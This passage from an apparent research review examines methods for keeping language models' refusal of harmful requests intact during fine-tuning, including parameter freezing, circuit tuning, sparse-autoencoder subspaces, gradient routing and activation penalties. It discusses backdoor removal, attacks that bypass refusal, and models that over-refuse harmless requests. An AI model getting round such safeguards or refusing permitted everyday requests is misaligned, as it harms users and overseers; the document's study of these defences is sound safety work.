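Freezing more parameters leaves fewer weights that can do this, but a few are enough. In their largest setting, Li and Kim froze about 87% of Llama 3's units and its first 12 blocks, yet the harmful-response rate still rose from 3% to 18.7% after Alpaca training. In reasoning models, this could happen through the refusal-suppressing attention heads that Yin and colleagues found.

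The idea of alternative pathways fits these results, but Wei and colleagues measured only the model's answers, not the pathways themselves. They took the idea from Lee and colleagues (2024), who found that training GPT-2 to avoid toxic language taught it to bypass the parts that produce such language without removing them. The weights that Wei and colleagues froze may also have been a poor choice, given how much SNIP's selections vary with the requests used to make them.

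One could distinguish between these explanations by running the original and fine-tuned models on the same harmful request and copying the frozen parts' activations from the original into the fine-tuned model. If refusal returned, fine-tuning had changed the inputs to those parts. If it didn't, something else in the model was overriding them, or they were never enough to produce refusal.

### Circuit tuning in SafeSeek

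The alternative is to leave most of the model frozen and train only a small circuit. In *SafeSeek*, Yu and colleagues call this Safety Circuit Tuning. They take the circuit that their mask search has found and minimise the training loss by changing only its parameters:

minimise L(θ_circuit, θ_rest) over θ_circuit, with θ_rest fixed

They first used circuit tuning to remove a backdoor, by training only the backdoor circuit on clean data. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to zero while leaving 98% of the parameters unchanged. LoRA also cut it to zero and left almost the same accuracy on GSM8K (68.8%, against 68.4% for circuit tuning), so the advantage of circuit tuning was that it changed fewer parameters.

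The refusal experiment is closer to a problem developers face. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on HelpSteer2, a dataset meant to make answers more helpful, and measured how often it still responded harmlessly to AdvBench requests. The harmless rate fell from 95.0% to 89.3% with LoRA, but only to about 94.0% with SafeSeek's method. The appendix gives slightly different figures for what appears to be the same experiment: a fall from 94.5% to 89.8% with LoRA and to 93.8% with SafeSeek. For Qwen3-8B, the rate fell from 100% to 97.6% with LoRA and to 99.2% with SafeSeek.

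The paper is inconsistent about which parameters the method trained in the helpfulness experiment. The abstract describes "excluding this circuit during helpfulness fine-tuning", which means freezing the safety circuit and training the rest. The method section defines the opposite procedure, training only the circuit. The results in the main text also describe fine-tuning "exclusively" the safety circuits, and a figure caption in the appendix attributes "minimal parameter updates" to the method. The appendix says that the backdoor experiment trained only the backdoor circuit, but doesn't specify which parameters changed in the helpfulness experiment. Most of this evidence suggests that the method trained only the safety circuit, but it isn't conclusive.

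The two procedures would support different conclusions. If Yu and colleagues froze the safety circuit, the result is a modest success for freezing in a newer model than Llama 2. If they trained only the safety circuit, refusal survived even though the parts most involved in it were trained on data that rewards helpfulness. That would be surprising if the circuit controls refusal, unless the training changed too little to matter. A comparison with the same number of randomly chosen parameters would help rule out that explanation, but the paper doesn't include one for this experiment.

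It is also unclear how much the models learned. Yu and colleagues report that Llama's GSM8K accuracy was 72.5% before training, 72.3% after their method and 71.3% after LoRA. Qwen3 scored 83.8% after their method and 82.6% after LoRA, while the paper elsewhere reports 90.0% for the original model. These results measure how much mathematical ability the models kept, but not whether their answers became more helpful. A method that barely changed the model would also preserve its refusals and mathematical ability.

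### Training a refusal circuit found before alignment

In *SafeEvo* (October 2026), Yu and colleagues use the same kind of mask search at an earlier stage. They start with models that refuse only some harmful requests, find a small circuit that produces refusals when run alone, and then restrict safety training to that circuit. They aim to make the models refuse more harmful requests without changing the parts that other abilities depend on.

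Their search covers only MLP neurons. It trains one set of switches, so that the selected neurons produce refusals and all the others produce harmful answers. The neurons it selects make up less than 1% of the candidates. To train them, Yu and colleagues add a mask to LoRA:

W′ = W + M × B × A

B and A are LoRA's small matrices, and M is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron in the circuit and a 0 for every other neuron. If a layer has three neurons and only the first is in the circuit, M has 1, 0, 0 on its diagonal. Whatever values B and A take in training, the second and third rows of the product of the three matrices are zero, so those neurons keep their original weights. All the attention weights stay fixed too.

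Yu and colleagues tried two kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to reproduce written refusals, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of a safe answer relative to a harmful answer to the same request. They compared their method with ordinary LoRA and with training the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

In each cell below, the first number is the harmful-response rate on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The second is the share of harmless but alarming-sounding XSTest requests that the model refused. Lower is better for both.

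| Model and training | Before training | LoRA | Random neurons | Refusal circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B, SFT | 50.3% / 0.8% | 17.0% / 18.8% | 18.9% / 2.8% | 5.7% / 1.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 50.3% / 0.8% | 17.0% / 2.8% | 6.9% / 3.6% | 0.6% / 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 34.0% / 5.2% | 0.6% / 28.4% | 20.8% / 5.6% | 6.9% / 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 34.0% / 5.2% | 0.0% / 34.8% | 0.0% / 8.0% | 0.0% / 17.6% |
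| Mistral-7B-Instruct, SFT | 39.6% / 0.8% | 0.6% / 7.6% | 9.4% / 5.2% | 2.5% / 5.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, DPO | 39.6% / 0.8% | 16.4% / 4.8% | 37.7% / 2.0% | 7.6% / 5.6% |

The comparison with random neurons is the most informative because both methods change the same number of neurons. Training the circuit gave a lower harmful-response rate than training random neurons in five of the six cases and tied in the other. Yu and colleagues repeated the SFT runs with four random seeds, and the average rates for the circuit and random neurons were 5.5% and 20.3% in Llama, 11.3% and 19.8% in Qwen, and 5.4% and 12.6% in Mistral. In Llama, the worst circuit run had a rate of 8.8%, while the best of 18 runs with random neurons had a rate of 11.3%. So the choice of neurons seems to matter for learning to refuse.

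Which neurons are trained doesn't seem to affect how well a model keeps its mathematical ability. After SFT, the three models averaged 54.9% on GSM8K with circuit training and 54.7% with random neurons, compared with 52.3% with LoRA and 55.6% before training. Changing only a few neurons was apparently enough to avoid most of the loss. After DPO, LoRA scored highest, averaging 57.0%, compared with 54.7% for circuit training and 55.0% for random neurons. The claim that circuit training preserves utility better than ordinary alignment holds for mathematics after SFT but not after DPO.

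Training only a small set of neurons can also give bad results. Yu and colleagues built a version of SN-Tune that trained about as many parts of Llama as their own method. It chose those parts by SN-Tune's scores and included attention. The resulting model fulfilled none of the HarmBench requests, but it refused 86.4% of the harmless XSTest requests, and its GSM8K score dropped from 50.3% to 31.5%.

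XSTest also contains 200 harmful requests worded to resemble the harmless ones, and after SFT the circuit-trained models fulfilled more of these than the LoRA models did. Llama fulfilled 62.0% after circuit training, only slightly fewer than the 64.5% before training, and 50.5% after LoRA. The rates for Qwen and Mistral were 47.5% and 51.0% after circuit training, and 30.5% and 40.0% after LoRA. The circuit may have learned to refuse obviously harmful requests without learning to recognise less obvious ones. After DPO, circuit training did slightly better than LoRA on these requests in Llama and Mistral but much worse in Qwen.

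The comparison with LoRA is also flawed for Llama. The circuit run for SFT used a batch size of 16 and a checkpoint chosen after its results had levelled off, while the standard recipe used a batch size of 4. These choices may explain some of the difference in results.

Yu and colleagues found that the circuit is not unique. Separate searches of the same model produced circuits with an average overlap of only 0.26, though each could produce refusals on its own. When they tracked the circuit through ordinary safety training, starting each search from the previous result, the overlap between consecutive checkpoints fell from 0.98 to 0.78. They suggest that this drift spreads changes into parts that other abilities need, which could explain the alignment tax, the utility a model loses when training makes it safer. The better GSM8K scores after circuit training with SFT fit this explanation,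 but training random neurons gave equally good scores, which suggests that changing fewer neurons simply does less damage.

A developer who wants to improve a model's reasoning usually works in the opposite order, because the model has already learned to refuse and still has to learn mathematics. Yu and colleagues did not train their aligned models further on new tasks, so whether refusal learned within one circuit is easier to freeze afterwards is unknown. It might be, since the developer would know exactly which neurons the safety training had changed. But this refusal would also be vulnerable to the bypasses that defeat other frozen parts.

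### Starting from sparse-autoencoder features

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them awkward units to train. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) instead uses directions in a model's activations, found with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a list of many thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for a single concept and has its own direction.

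The SAILS method works in four steps. First, it runs safe and unsafe responses through the model and finds the features whose average activation differs most between the two groups. Second, it reduces the directions of those features to a smaller set at right angles to one another. Third, it initializes LoRA's matrix B with this set, scaled by 0.1. Fourth, it trains the LoRA matrices on examples of safe behaviour in the usual way.

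Matrix B determines which directions of the output LoRA can change. If B has two columns, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), then LoRA can change the first two coordinates of the output but not the third. SAILS starts with B's columns in the safety subspace, so the update is initially confined to that subspace. But B changes during training, and the main version of the method doesn't keep it there. SAILS is better described as choosing where training starts than as restricting which parameters it updates.

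It worked well as a starting point. Wang and colleagues trained three base models and had another model, Kimi K2, score their answers from 1 to 5. The harmful-response rate for Gemma-2-9B, again counting only scores of 5, was 0.4% with SAILS, 4.8% with ordinary LoRA and 7.0% with full fine-tuning. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 0.8%, 5.2% and 6.0%. SAILS and LoRA both trained about 0.2% as many parameters as full fine-tuning.

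They also tested an extra penalty that discourages activations outside the safety subspace. In Gemma-2-2B, the penalty alone lowered the harmful-response rate from 8.4% with ordinary LoRA to 6.2%. The special starting point alone, which leaves training free to depart from the subspace, gave 2.6%, and adding the penalty raised this to 3.8%. These results would be expected if the subspace captures only part of what refusal depends on, though each figure may also carry some noise.

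Wang and colleagues give a mathematical argument for using autoencoder features. They measure the error of an estimated subspace by comparing two projection matrices:

E = ‖P_estimated − P_true‖

If the true safety subspace has r dimensions, the difference between the average safe and unsafe activations gives only one direction in it, leaving an error of √(r − 1). With r = 10, the error is 3 no matter how much data one collects. Selecting individual autoencoder features can recover all ten directions if the autoencoder separates concepts cleanly.

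The proof is sound under its assumptions, but it compares a method that can return many directions with one that can return only one. Ordinary activations can also yield several directions, as Wei and colleagues showed with singular value decomposition. The proof therefore shows that a single average difference can't recover a subspace with more than one dimension, but it doesn't show that autoencoders are necessary. The main experiments also don't compare SAILS with starting from random directions of the same size, which would show how much it matters which directions SAILS starts from.

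The subspace seems to cover more than refusal. Wang and colleagues' examples of its features include "Data privacy and user consent", "Legal considerations and regulations" and "Governance and ethics in research". A safe answer may mention these subjects, but a model could represent them without refusing anything. At least some of the selected features affect behaviour, since amplifying them reduced the toxicity of answers to harmful prompts by up to 32% and suppressing them increased it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the subspace shifts during training, which limits how well the original features explain the finished model.

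### Assigning functions from the start

All the methods so far begin with a trained model and look for parts that already serve a function. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) avoid the search in *Gradient Routing*. They decide in advance which part of a network should learn from which data, and mask the gradients accordingly. In its simplest form, the mask in the update rule now depends on the training example x:

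new W = W − η × m(x) × gradient

Suppose a network has two weights, and a developer reserves the first for biology. A passage about viruses gives gradients of 0.3 and 0.5. Multiplying these by a mask of (1, 0) leaves 0.3 and 0, so only the first weight changes, and whatever the network learns from the passage is stored there. A passage about history could use the mask (0, 1). After training, the developer can delete the first weight to remove what the network learned about biology.

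The developer doesn't have to label every passage. Cloud and colleagues found that masking a limited part of the data could still localise a capability. Their proposed explanation, which they call absorption, is that once the reserved part begins to handle a subject, it also helps predict unlabelled passages on that subject, leaving less for the other weights to learn.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea further with a method called selective gradient masking. Text labelled as biology updates only the reserved weights. When the model trains on text labelled as something else, the reserved weights are off, so training adjusts the other weights to work without them. Unlabelled text can update all the weights.

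In one experiment on selective gradient masking, researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, set the biology weights to zero, and then trained the model on biology again to see how quickly the knowledge returned. It took 350 steps to reach the level of an ordinary model. Another model took only 50 steps after its biology knowledge had been suppressed with RMU, an unlearning method applied after training. Fast recovery suggests that the knowledge was still in the weights, so the slower recovery is good evidence that selective gradient masking had kept much of it out of the rest of the network. The method also coped better with labelling errors than filtering biology out of the training data.

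These experiments isolate knowledge of a subject, which does not show that refusal can be isolated. A developer can label a passage as biology and send its gradients to one region of the model. But refusal applies to every subject, and it draws on the same understanding of a request that the model needs to answer it. A region trained only on refusals might learn to write an apology while other parts of the model learned to recognise harm. Cloud and colleagues also separated two behaviours in an agent that moved around a small grid. That is closer to isolating refusal, but the agent was far simpler than a language model.

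Gradient routing also has a different goal. It puts a capability in a known part of the network so that the developer can remove it, and it succeeds if the rest of the network works without that part. A developer who wants to protect refusal needs the part responsible for it to keep controlling the model's answers while the rest of the network changes. Even if gradient routing put refusal in a known part, later training could still weaken the inputs to that part or override its output.

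## Holding internal activations in place during training

A developer can let a model's weights change during training but add a penalty to the loss when certain activations move away from their original values. Freezing a component's weights doesn't keep its outputs constant, and it stops the component from learning, which is a problem if the model also needs that component for reasoning.

This could work even if refusal and reasoning use the same neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The model refuses more readily when the sum of their activations is higher, and it reasons better when the first is more active than the second. Freezing either neuron would therefore interfere with learning to reason. But if training raises the first activation by 3 and lowers the second by 3, the difference grows by 6 and the sum stays the same. This is possible because the refusal direction, (1, 1),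 is at right angles to the reasoning direction, (1, −1).

Directions at right angles to each other within one layer of a real network are not necessarily independent. *RefusalGuard* cites earlier evidence that changing activations along one refusal direction can alter the effect of another at right angles to it.

### The safety and reasoning directions

Zhu and colleagues tried this approach on the 3B and 7B Qwen2.5 models, the two that refused less after reasoning training in their experiments. To find a safety direction for each layer, they paired 520 harmful AdvBench requests with a fixed refusal and with the compliant reply that AdvBench supplies. They ran both conversations through the original model and compared the activations at the last token:

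s = average of (h_refuse − h_comply)

Ŝ = s / ‖s‖

Dividing by the length ‖s‖ gives a direction of length 1. Both conversations contain the same request, so the request's subject should largely cancel out. But every refusal used the same text, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the direction may not cover the variety of natural refusals.

The reasoning direction is the average difference between activations on correct solutions and on the model's own incorrect ones, across four collections of mathematics and science problems. The correct solutions came from reference answers, such as official competition solutions, so the direction may partly separate human writing from the model's. Judging by the example counts, the correct and incorrect solutions also appear to belong to different questions, so the direction could also reflect how difficult the questions are.

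They compared the two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. They first rescaled the activations so that a few highly variable dimensions would not dominate the result. The similarity was negative from layer 10 onward in the 3B model and from layer 4 onward in the 7B model, counting layers from 0. Its average size was about 0.13 in the layers they first chose to protect, so a step of length 1 along the reasoning direction would move the rescaled activations about 0.13 backwards along the safety direction. In the last layers of the 7B model, the similarity reached −0.75.

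Zhu and colleagues conclude that better reasoning slightly but systematically reduces safety. The consistent sign across layers is weaker evidence for this than the number of layers suggests, because neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream. The 3B model also doesn't fit the explanation well, because reasoning training moved activations towards refusal on average in layers 27 to 31, which had some of the model's most negative similarities. The paper reports similarities only for the two models that lost refusals, so it is unclear whether a negative similarity predicts that loss.

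### Choosing layers and reading the decision

To decide which layers to protect, Zhu and colleagues looked for those where training had changed the model's handling of harmful requests in particular. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure that is 1 if two sets of activations have the same structure and lower if they differ. For each layer, they compared the original and fine-tuned models on 300 harmful HEx-PHI requests and 300 harmless Alpaca instructions:

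r = (1 − CKA on harmful requests) / (1 − CKA on harmless requests)

At layer 23 of the 3B model, CKA was 0.819 on harmful requests and 0.920 on harmless ones. Measured as 1 − CKA, activations changed about 2.3 times as much on harmful requests (0.181) as on harmless ones (0.080). This ratio peaked in layers 20–26 of the 3B model's 36 layers and in layers 15–19 of the 7B model's 28. Some early layers also had high ratios, but their activations had barely changed.

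Zhu and colleagues then trained two kinds of probe. One classified requests as harmful or harmless, and was about 98% accurate both before and after reasoning training. The other predicted which harmful requests the model would refuse. After reasoning training, it did no better at any layer than always guessing the more common outcome. They conclude that the models still recognise harm but no longer act on it, which fits Cao and colleagues' finding that this recognition persists after harmless fine-tuning.

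The evidence about the decision is weaker than the evidence about recognition. The original 3B model refused about 91% of the requests, so always guessing "refuse" was about 91% accurate. The probe first beat that guess at layer 18, where it was 92.3% accurate against 91.7%, a difference of about two requests in 300. The probe's accuracy fell to the guessing level, but the trained models still declined 75–80% of the requests, although the paper's introduction says that the refusal rate fell to chance.

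The probe may also have been applied too early, at the end of the request. After reasoning training, 46% of the 3B model's responses to harmful requests and 60% of the 7B model's included thinking text, which the original models never produced. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that a reasoning model's thinking text strongly influences whether it refuses. If these models decide whether to refuse while thinking, the probe would fail even if nothing had damaged that decision.

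### The Safety-Direction Penalty

For each layer, Zhu and colleagues measure how far training has moved the activations along the safety direction:

d = (h_new − h_original) · Ŝ

A negative d means that the model has moved towards complying. They then add the average squared displacement to the ordinary training loss:

loss = ordinary loss + γ × (1 / number of penalised layers) × Σ d²

The constant γ sets the strength of the penalty, and their main experiments use 0.5.

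Suppose the penalty covers two layers, A and B, each with two activations and the safety direction (0.6, 0.8). Training changes layer A's activations by (−5, 0) and layer B's by (3, −1). The displacements are

A: −5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = −3

B: 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1

The average of the squares is (9 + 1) / 2 = 5, so the penalty adds 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 to the loss. If layer A had instead changed by the same amount in the direction (4, −3), its displacement would have been 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 and the penalty only 0.25. The penalty therefore doesn't restrict changes at right angles to the safety direction. Because the displacements are squared, a shift towards refusal adds as much to the loss as an equal shift towards complying, so the penalty preserves the original behaviour rather than improving it.

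Training uses no harmful requests. At each step, the model processes the same reasoning example with its LoRA matrices switched on and then off, and the difference gives d. The constraint still carried over to harmful requests, on which the 7B model's average displacement in the penalised layers was −7.08 without the penalty and 0.05 with it. Zhu and colleagues argue that it carries over because the weight change is the same for every input, but this does not guarantee the result, since the same weight change can affect different inputs differently.

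They also report that displacement correlates with harm across individual requests, at 0.475 in the 3B model and 0.277 in the 7B model. They interpret this to mean that larger shifts away from refusal go with more harmful answers. But shifts away from refusal have negative values, so a positive correlation supports this interpretation only if they subtracted the new harm score from the old one, and they don't say which order they used.

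### Results in the two Qwen models

The table compares the original models with versions trained on reasoning data, with and without the penalty. SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. The AIME figures are averages over eight runs, with standard deviations.

| Model and training | Harmful-response rate | SafetyBench | GPQA | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
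| 3B, original | 10.0% | 69.1% | 29.7% | 4.2 ± 2.4% | 0.4 ± 1.2% |
| 3B, no penalty | 20.3% | 57.9% | 28.6% | 5.8 ± 3.5% | 4.2 ± 3.5% |
| 3B, penalty | 10.0% | 69.6% | 25.9% | 3.8 ± 3.1% | 2.5 ± 1.4% |
| 7B, original | 13.3% | 79.5% | 33.3% | 10.4 ± 3.3% | 10.4 ± 6.8% |
| 7B, no penalty | 25.3% | 76.5% | 35.7% | 10.8 ± 5.6% | 7.5 ± 3.5% |
| 7B, penalty | 11.3% | 79.4% | 31.3% | 15.0 ± 2.9% | 9.6 ± 5.1% |

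Both safety measures returned to about their original levels. On the GPQA science questions, the penalised models scored 2.7 and 4.5 points lower than the unpenalised ones, and lower than the originals. Each GPQA score comes from a single run on 448 questions, so chance could explain either difference. The AIME scores are even less informative because each year's test has only 30 problems, which makes one problem worth 3.3 points. Most of the AIME differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

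The harmful-response rate is also noisy. In the 3B model, Zhu and colleagues tried six penalty strengths:

| Penalty strength γ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful-response rate | 20.3% | 7.7% | 10.3% | 18.0% | 10.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |

A penalty of 0.01 did better than one of 0.1, which suggests that chance can move the result by several points. Still, all six penalised runs had a lower rate than the unpenalised one. HEx-PHI is also a favourable test for the method, because the researchers used its requests to choose the layers.

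The 3B model's responses are less reassuring. With the penalty, it wrote thinking text for every harmful request, and 181 of its 300 responses fell into repetitive loops that ended in a refusal or were cut off. These were graded as refusals, although 56 of them contained some harmful content. Counting those 56 as harmful would raise the rate of harmful responses from 10.0% to 28.7%. Only 89 responses were ordinary refusals. The paper gives no such breakdown for the unpenalised model, which may have looped too, so a fair comparison isn't possible. Still, "restores safety" overstates the result, because the penalised model fell into loops on most harmful requests.

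The 7B model recovered mainly by using its new thinking habit less often. The penalty reduced the share of its responses to harmful requests that included thinking text from 60% to 18%, but about 40% of the responses with thinking were still harmful. This kind of recovery may not help a developer who wants a model to think before every answer.

### Displacement compensation

The 7B model recovered when the penalty covered layers 15–19, but the first attempt with the 3B model failed. Penalising layers 20–26 kept their average displacement close to zero, yet the harmful-response rate fell only from 20.3% to 18.7%. The later layers still shifted about as much as without a penalty. Zhu and colleagues call this displacement compensation, where suppressing the shift in some layers allows it to persist or grow in others.

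| Layers penalised in the 3B model | Average displacement, layers 20–26 | Average displacement, layers 27–35 | Harmful-response rate | SafetyBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −0.01 | −2.81 | 20.3% | 57.9% |
| 20–21 | −0.94 | −5.37 | 14.3% | 46.0% |
| 20–26 | 0.09 | −3.01 | 18.7% | 62.8% |
| 19–32 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 10.0% | 69.6% |

When the penalty covered only layers 20 and 21, the average size of the shift in layers 22–26 grew 2.8-fold, the clearest sign of compensation. When it covered layers 19–32, the average shift in the later layers nearly disappeared and the harmful-response rate returned to 10.0%. That average still included shifts in opposite directions. Layer 33, the first outside the penalty, shifted by 4.7 towards refusal, and layer 35 shifted by 3.5 away from it.

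The table also weakens the evidence linking displacement to harm. The model with the penalty on layers 20 and 21 shifted furthest away from refusal, but it fulfilled fewer harmful requests than the model with the penalty on layers 20–26. Average displacement therefore doesn't fully explain the harmful-response rate, though the rest may be chance.

Penalising more layers can also make a model less safe. When Zhu and colleagues extended the penalty from layers 15–19 to layers 15–23 in the 7B model, the harmful-response rate rose from 11.3% to 19.3%, and the shift in layer 24 more than doubled. They attribute this to layers 21–23, where activations had changed more on harmless requests than on harmful ones, and propose penalising only layers with a harmful-to-harmless ratio above 1. But they left out several neighbouring layers of the 3B model that also had ratios above 1, so choosing the layers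 still took some judgement.

### Penalising every layer

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, avoided having to choose layers by applying a similar penalty to all of them. Their method, ProCon, treats the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests as a direction, and penalises changes in how far the model's activations on training examples extend along it. They found that this direction rotated during ordinary training, most sharply in the first pass through the data, so they also tried a strong penalty at the start, followed by ordinary training.

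They trained three chat models on about 6,700 worked reasoning problems and 10,000 general instructions. The table gives the average harmful-response rate over two sets of plain requests and four attacks designed to defeat refusal. A response counts as harmful if it contains no stock refusal phrase.

| Model | Before training | No penalty | Light penalty throughout | Strong early penalty | Strong early penalty and 1,000 safety examples |
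| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 6% | 61% | 29% | 20% | 13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6% | 71% | 63% | 38% | 9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 19% | 69% | 36% | 34% | 18% |

Llama 2 and Qwen2 learned much more from this training than the two Qwen2.5 models did from theirs, so they are a better test of whether a penalty blocks learning. Llama 2's accuracy on new reasoning problems rose from 41.6% to 66.0% without a penalty and to 66.4% with a strong penalty early in training. The early penalty required longer training, and a strong penalty throughout reduced the gains. Constraining activations worked better in this set-up than freezing a block of safety layers, which left a harmful-response rate of 47% and raised accuracy to only 59.6%.

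The safety examples account for some of the benefit in the last column. Without any penalty, they lowered Llama 2's rate from 61% to 35%. Adding the strong early penalty lowered it to 13%.

### Anchoring a circuit while a model trains itself

In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) hold a set of features in place instead of one direction per layer. They study self-evolution, in which a model keeps training on problems and answers that it generates itself, so a developer has less chance to check what it is learning. After 500 steps of a method that trains mathematical reasoning, the refusal rate on AdvBench requests had fallen from 99% to 70% in Qwen3-4B, from 99% to 75% in Gemma-2-2B and from 96% to 72% in Llama-3.2-1B.

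The features come from transcoders, separate networks that imitate a model's MLP blocks using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Liu and colleagues score each feature by its effect on the probability of refusing:

attribution score = f × ∂ log p(refusal | request) / ∂f

Here f is the feature's activation. If f is 3 and the gradient is 0.2, the score is 0.6, so switching the feature off should lower the log probability of refusing by about 0.6. The score has the same form as the SNIP score for weights, but it keeps the sign, so a feature that makes refusal less likely has a negative score.

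They averaged the scores over harmful requests in each of three collections (1,429 prompts in total) and kept the features above a cutoff. They then selected the features common to all three, 1.2–1.8% of the total. Setting these features to zero lowered Llama's refusal rate from 96.2% to 48.7%, while changing the same number of random features moved it by no more than about 8 percentage points. These features therefore matter for refusal, but Llama still refused about half the requests without them.

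Keeping only the features that the collections share should remove those tied to one collection's subject or wording. But Liu and colleagues don't remove features that also matter for ordinary tasks. When Li and colleagues tested SafeNeuron, most of the neurons they identified on every dataset also served ordinary tasks. The anchored set could therefore include many features that the model needs for any fluent answer.

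During self-evolution, the frozen transcoders read the model's activations on 64 reference prompts at each step, and the update becomes

new θ = θ + η × (g_task − λ × g_anchor)

Here θ is the model's weights, η is the learning rate and g_task is the gradient that improves performance on the task. The last term, g_anchor, is the gradient of the KL divergence between the original and current activations of the anchored features. KL divergence compares probability distributions and an activation is a single number, so the definition needs a further assumption. One version in the paper treats each activation as the centre of a bell curve with a fixed width σ, which gives

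anchor loss for one feature = (f_now − f_original)² / 2σ²

If σ is 1 and an activation falls from 3 to 1, the loss is 2. In this form, the anchor is the same kind of squared penalty that Zhu and colleagues use, applied to many features at once.

With the anchor, all three models kept refusing more than 95% of AdvBench requests, and their task scores rose about as much as without it. After 5,000 steps, Gemma-2-2B refused 95.8% of requests with the anchor and 61.2% without it, and its task scores were 45.4% and 45.8%, respectively. A penalty based on a separate model's safety scores for the answers was less effective at preserving refusals and reduced the task gains.

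The anchored models may also refuse too much. The paper reports that the chosen setting keeps refusals of harmless Alpaca instructions "below 18%", which is a high limit for everyday requests. It gives two values of λ for the main experiments, 0.1 and 0.8. In its test of different values, refusal of harmful requests reached only about 90% at 0.5, so 0.8 seems more likely to have produced the main results, along with the higher rate of unnecessary refusals.

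### Whether the circuit stays valid

Liu and colleagues identify the safety circuit once, in the original model, and anchor the same features throughout training. They justify this by claiming that circuits largely survive fine-tuning, citing Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. But Tigges and colleagues followed circuits for four simple tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, while models learned to predict general text. They note in a footnote that they did not study fine-tuning.

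These findings also only partly support using a fixed list. In a model with 160 million parameters, an attention head that had been copying the correct name into the answer stopped doing so partway through training. Later, the main head for identifying the next item in a sequence weakened while another head began doing the same thing. The model's overall method for the name task stayed the same throughout. If refusal behaves similarly, a model could keep refusing in the same way while a list of the parts responsible became outdated. An anchor might prevent this by keeping the original features active, but nobody has shown that it does.

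Fine-tuning on mathematics seems to change the connections between parts more than the parts themselves. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, tracked circuits while models learned tasks such as arithmetic and completing number sequences. Most of the heads and MLP blocks stayed in the circuit, but the connections changed at two to three times the rate of these components. An anchor holds the features' activations steady but leaves the connections free to change, so later layers could stop responding to a safety feature even if it stays as active as before.

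This gap also limits Liu and colleagues' mathematical guarantee. They prove that if the anchor loss is at most ε, the average probability of refusing can change by at most C√ε, where C is a constant. The proof assumes that refusal depends almost entirely on the anchored features, and that it depends on them in the same way before and after training. Their ablation left Llama refusing 48.7% of requests, which counts against the first assumption. Training that changes later layers could make the second false.

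Other evidence makes a fixed set of features look more reasonable. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found that training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics mainly shifted a small subset of sparse-autoencoder features in one layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) found that features learned from a base diffusion model worked nearly as well in its instruction-tuned version, except in the deepest layer, though diffusion models generate text differently from Qwen. The high refusal rate after 5,000 steps also suggests that the anchored features, or something they support, still worked.

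A developer could check whether the circuit moved during training by setting the anchored features to zero again afterward and seeing whether this still cuts refusals by about half. Liu and colleagues don't report this test, but Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, ran a similar one on refusal directions. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in a row, mixing in examples of refusals. In Llama, most refusals remained after they removed the refusal direction found in the trained model itself, so a single direction no longer controlled refusal. Training on refusal examples also made the models safer than training them to match the original model's predictions, even though it rotated the refusal direction more.

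Those examples may have taught the models new ways to refuse, which a penalty alone would not do. An old refusal direction can also remain useful after refusal has moved to another layer. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) added Llama-2-7b-chat's original refusal direction to the medically trained version, at the layer where refusal was now easiest to find. The success rate of GCG attacks fell from 31% to 4%.

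## What targeted protection costs

A model can keep refusing harmful requests and still be worse than it was before a developer protected it. Four costs are worth measuring:

- Lost utility: the fall in scores on ordinary tests, such as mathematics or general knowledge.
- Over-refusal: the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, usually ones that sound alarming.
- Less room to learn: how much less the model gains from new training than it would with nothing held in place.
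- Dependence on a few components: how much refusal disappears when someone removes or changes a small number of parts.

Nearly all the protection studies tested utility, but they covered the other effects unevenly. Liu and colleagues, who anchored features, and Yu and colleagues, in *SafeEvo*, also tested whether their models refused harmless requests. Li and Kim report no such test for their frozen models. Du and colleagues gave the clearest measure of learning, because their models gained a lot from unrestricted training. Researchers usually tested how much the original model depended on its safety parts while they were looking for those parts, and seldom repeated the test on the protected model. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did repeat it.

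### The tax on reasoning

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the alignment tax on reasoning, also called the safety tax, as

tax = max(0, reasoning score before safety training − reasoning score after)

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) made the best-known measurement in *Safety Tax*. They fully fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model, for five passes on 1,000 safety examples. One set paired harmful requests with a short, fixed thinking text and an immediate refusal, and the other, from SafeChain, had long thinking texts. They measured the harmful-response rate on 1,000 test requests.

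| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful-response rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
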